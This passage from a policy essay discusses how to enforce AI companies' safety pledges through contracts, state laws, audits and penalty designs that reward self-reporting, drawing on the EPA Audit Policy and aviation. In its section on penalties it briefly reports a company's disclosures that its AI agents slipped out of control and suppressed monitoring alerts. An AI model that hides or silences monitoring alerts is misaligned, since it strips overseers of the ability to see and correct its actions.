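A company can avoid some of these arguments about deception by putting its promise into a contract, as clothing companies did in Bangladesh. The other party can then sue if the company breaks the promise, but it has to want to enforce the contract. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to revisit his office's deal with OpenAI, which had allowed the company to complete its change to a for-profit structure. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) argues that the deal didn't adequately protect OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition wasn't a party to the deal, so it could only ask the attorney general to act.

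Legislators can also make a voluntary practice a legal requirement. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company still writes most of the rules in its framework.

Illinois will go further by requiring safety audits from 2028. Companies there will no longer be able to avoid scrutiny by declining to sign a pledge or dropping an evaluator they dislike. But requiring audits by law didn't make Gujarat's auditors honest, so the law's effect will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they are allowed to see and what happens when an audit finds a failure.

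### Do penalties discourage promises and disclosure?

The main objection to punishing broken pledges is that companies will respond by promising less and hiding more. California's suit makes this a real concern because it uses OpenAI's own reports about losing control of its agents and its October disclosure that agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Another company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to look for such problems, or at least not to write them down.

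Suppose a company discovers a violation that outsiders have a 10% chance of finding on their own, and the fine is $1 million however it comes to light. Reporting the violation costs the company $1 million, while keeping quiet costs $100,000 on average. Doubling the fine doubles that difference. But if the fine is $3 million for violations the company hid and $200,000 for those it reported, keeping quiet costs $300,000 on average, so reporting is cheaper.

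So the gap between the two penalties matters more than how harsh they are. The EPA's Audit Policy creates such a gap by reducing the part of a fine that reflects how serious the violation was. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a study of the policy, explains that a company gets only 75% off that part if it found the problem outside a systematic programme of self-auditing. The policy also excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm, and critics complain that it doesn't give companies an enforceable right to the reduction.

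Reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations may bring in mostly minor cases. The 2002 version of *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues) compared violations that companies reported under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Companies may have been hiding the worst problems, or the policy's exclusions may have kept serious cases out. Either way, a regulator that relied on voluntary disclosure would have underestimated how serious violations were.

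Penalties can also discourage careful companies from making promises. Suppose signing a pledge is worth $10 million to a company that intends to keep it but has a 5% chance of breaking it by accident. If the penalty is $300 million, the expected cost is $15 million, and the company won't sign. A smaller penalty for honest mistakes that a company quickly reports and corrects would solve this problem without protecting companies that never meant to keep their word.

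Companies can also respond by making their promises vaguer. Some AI companies replaced firm commitments with words such as "may" in 2025, before California's law took effect, so legal risk isn't the only reason they do this. A legal minimum limits the damage, because a company that must publish a framework and undergo an audit can't avoid those duties by promising nothing. If a company withdraws a pledge because the pledge might be enforced, it probably wasn't protecting the public much.

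Aviation's example should be applied to AI companies with care, because a pilot who reports a mistake usually gained nothing from it, while a company that skips a month of testing may gain a lead over its rivals. Forgiving the company just because it confessed would let it keep that lead, so it should at least have to finish the tests and give up what it gained. An engineer who reports the missing tests is much more like the pilot, and regulators can protect the engineer from dismissal while still penalising the company.
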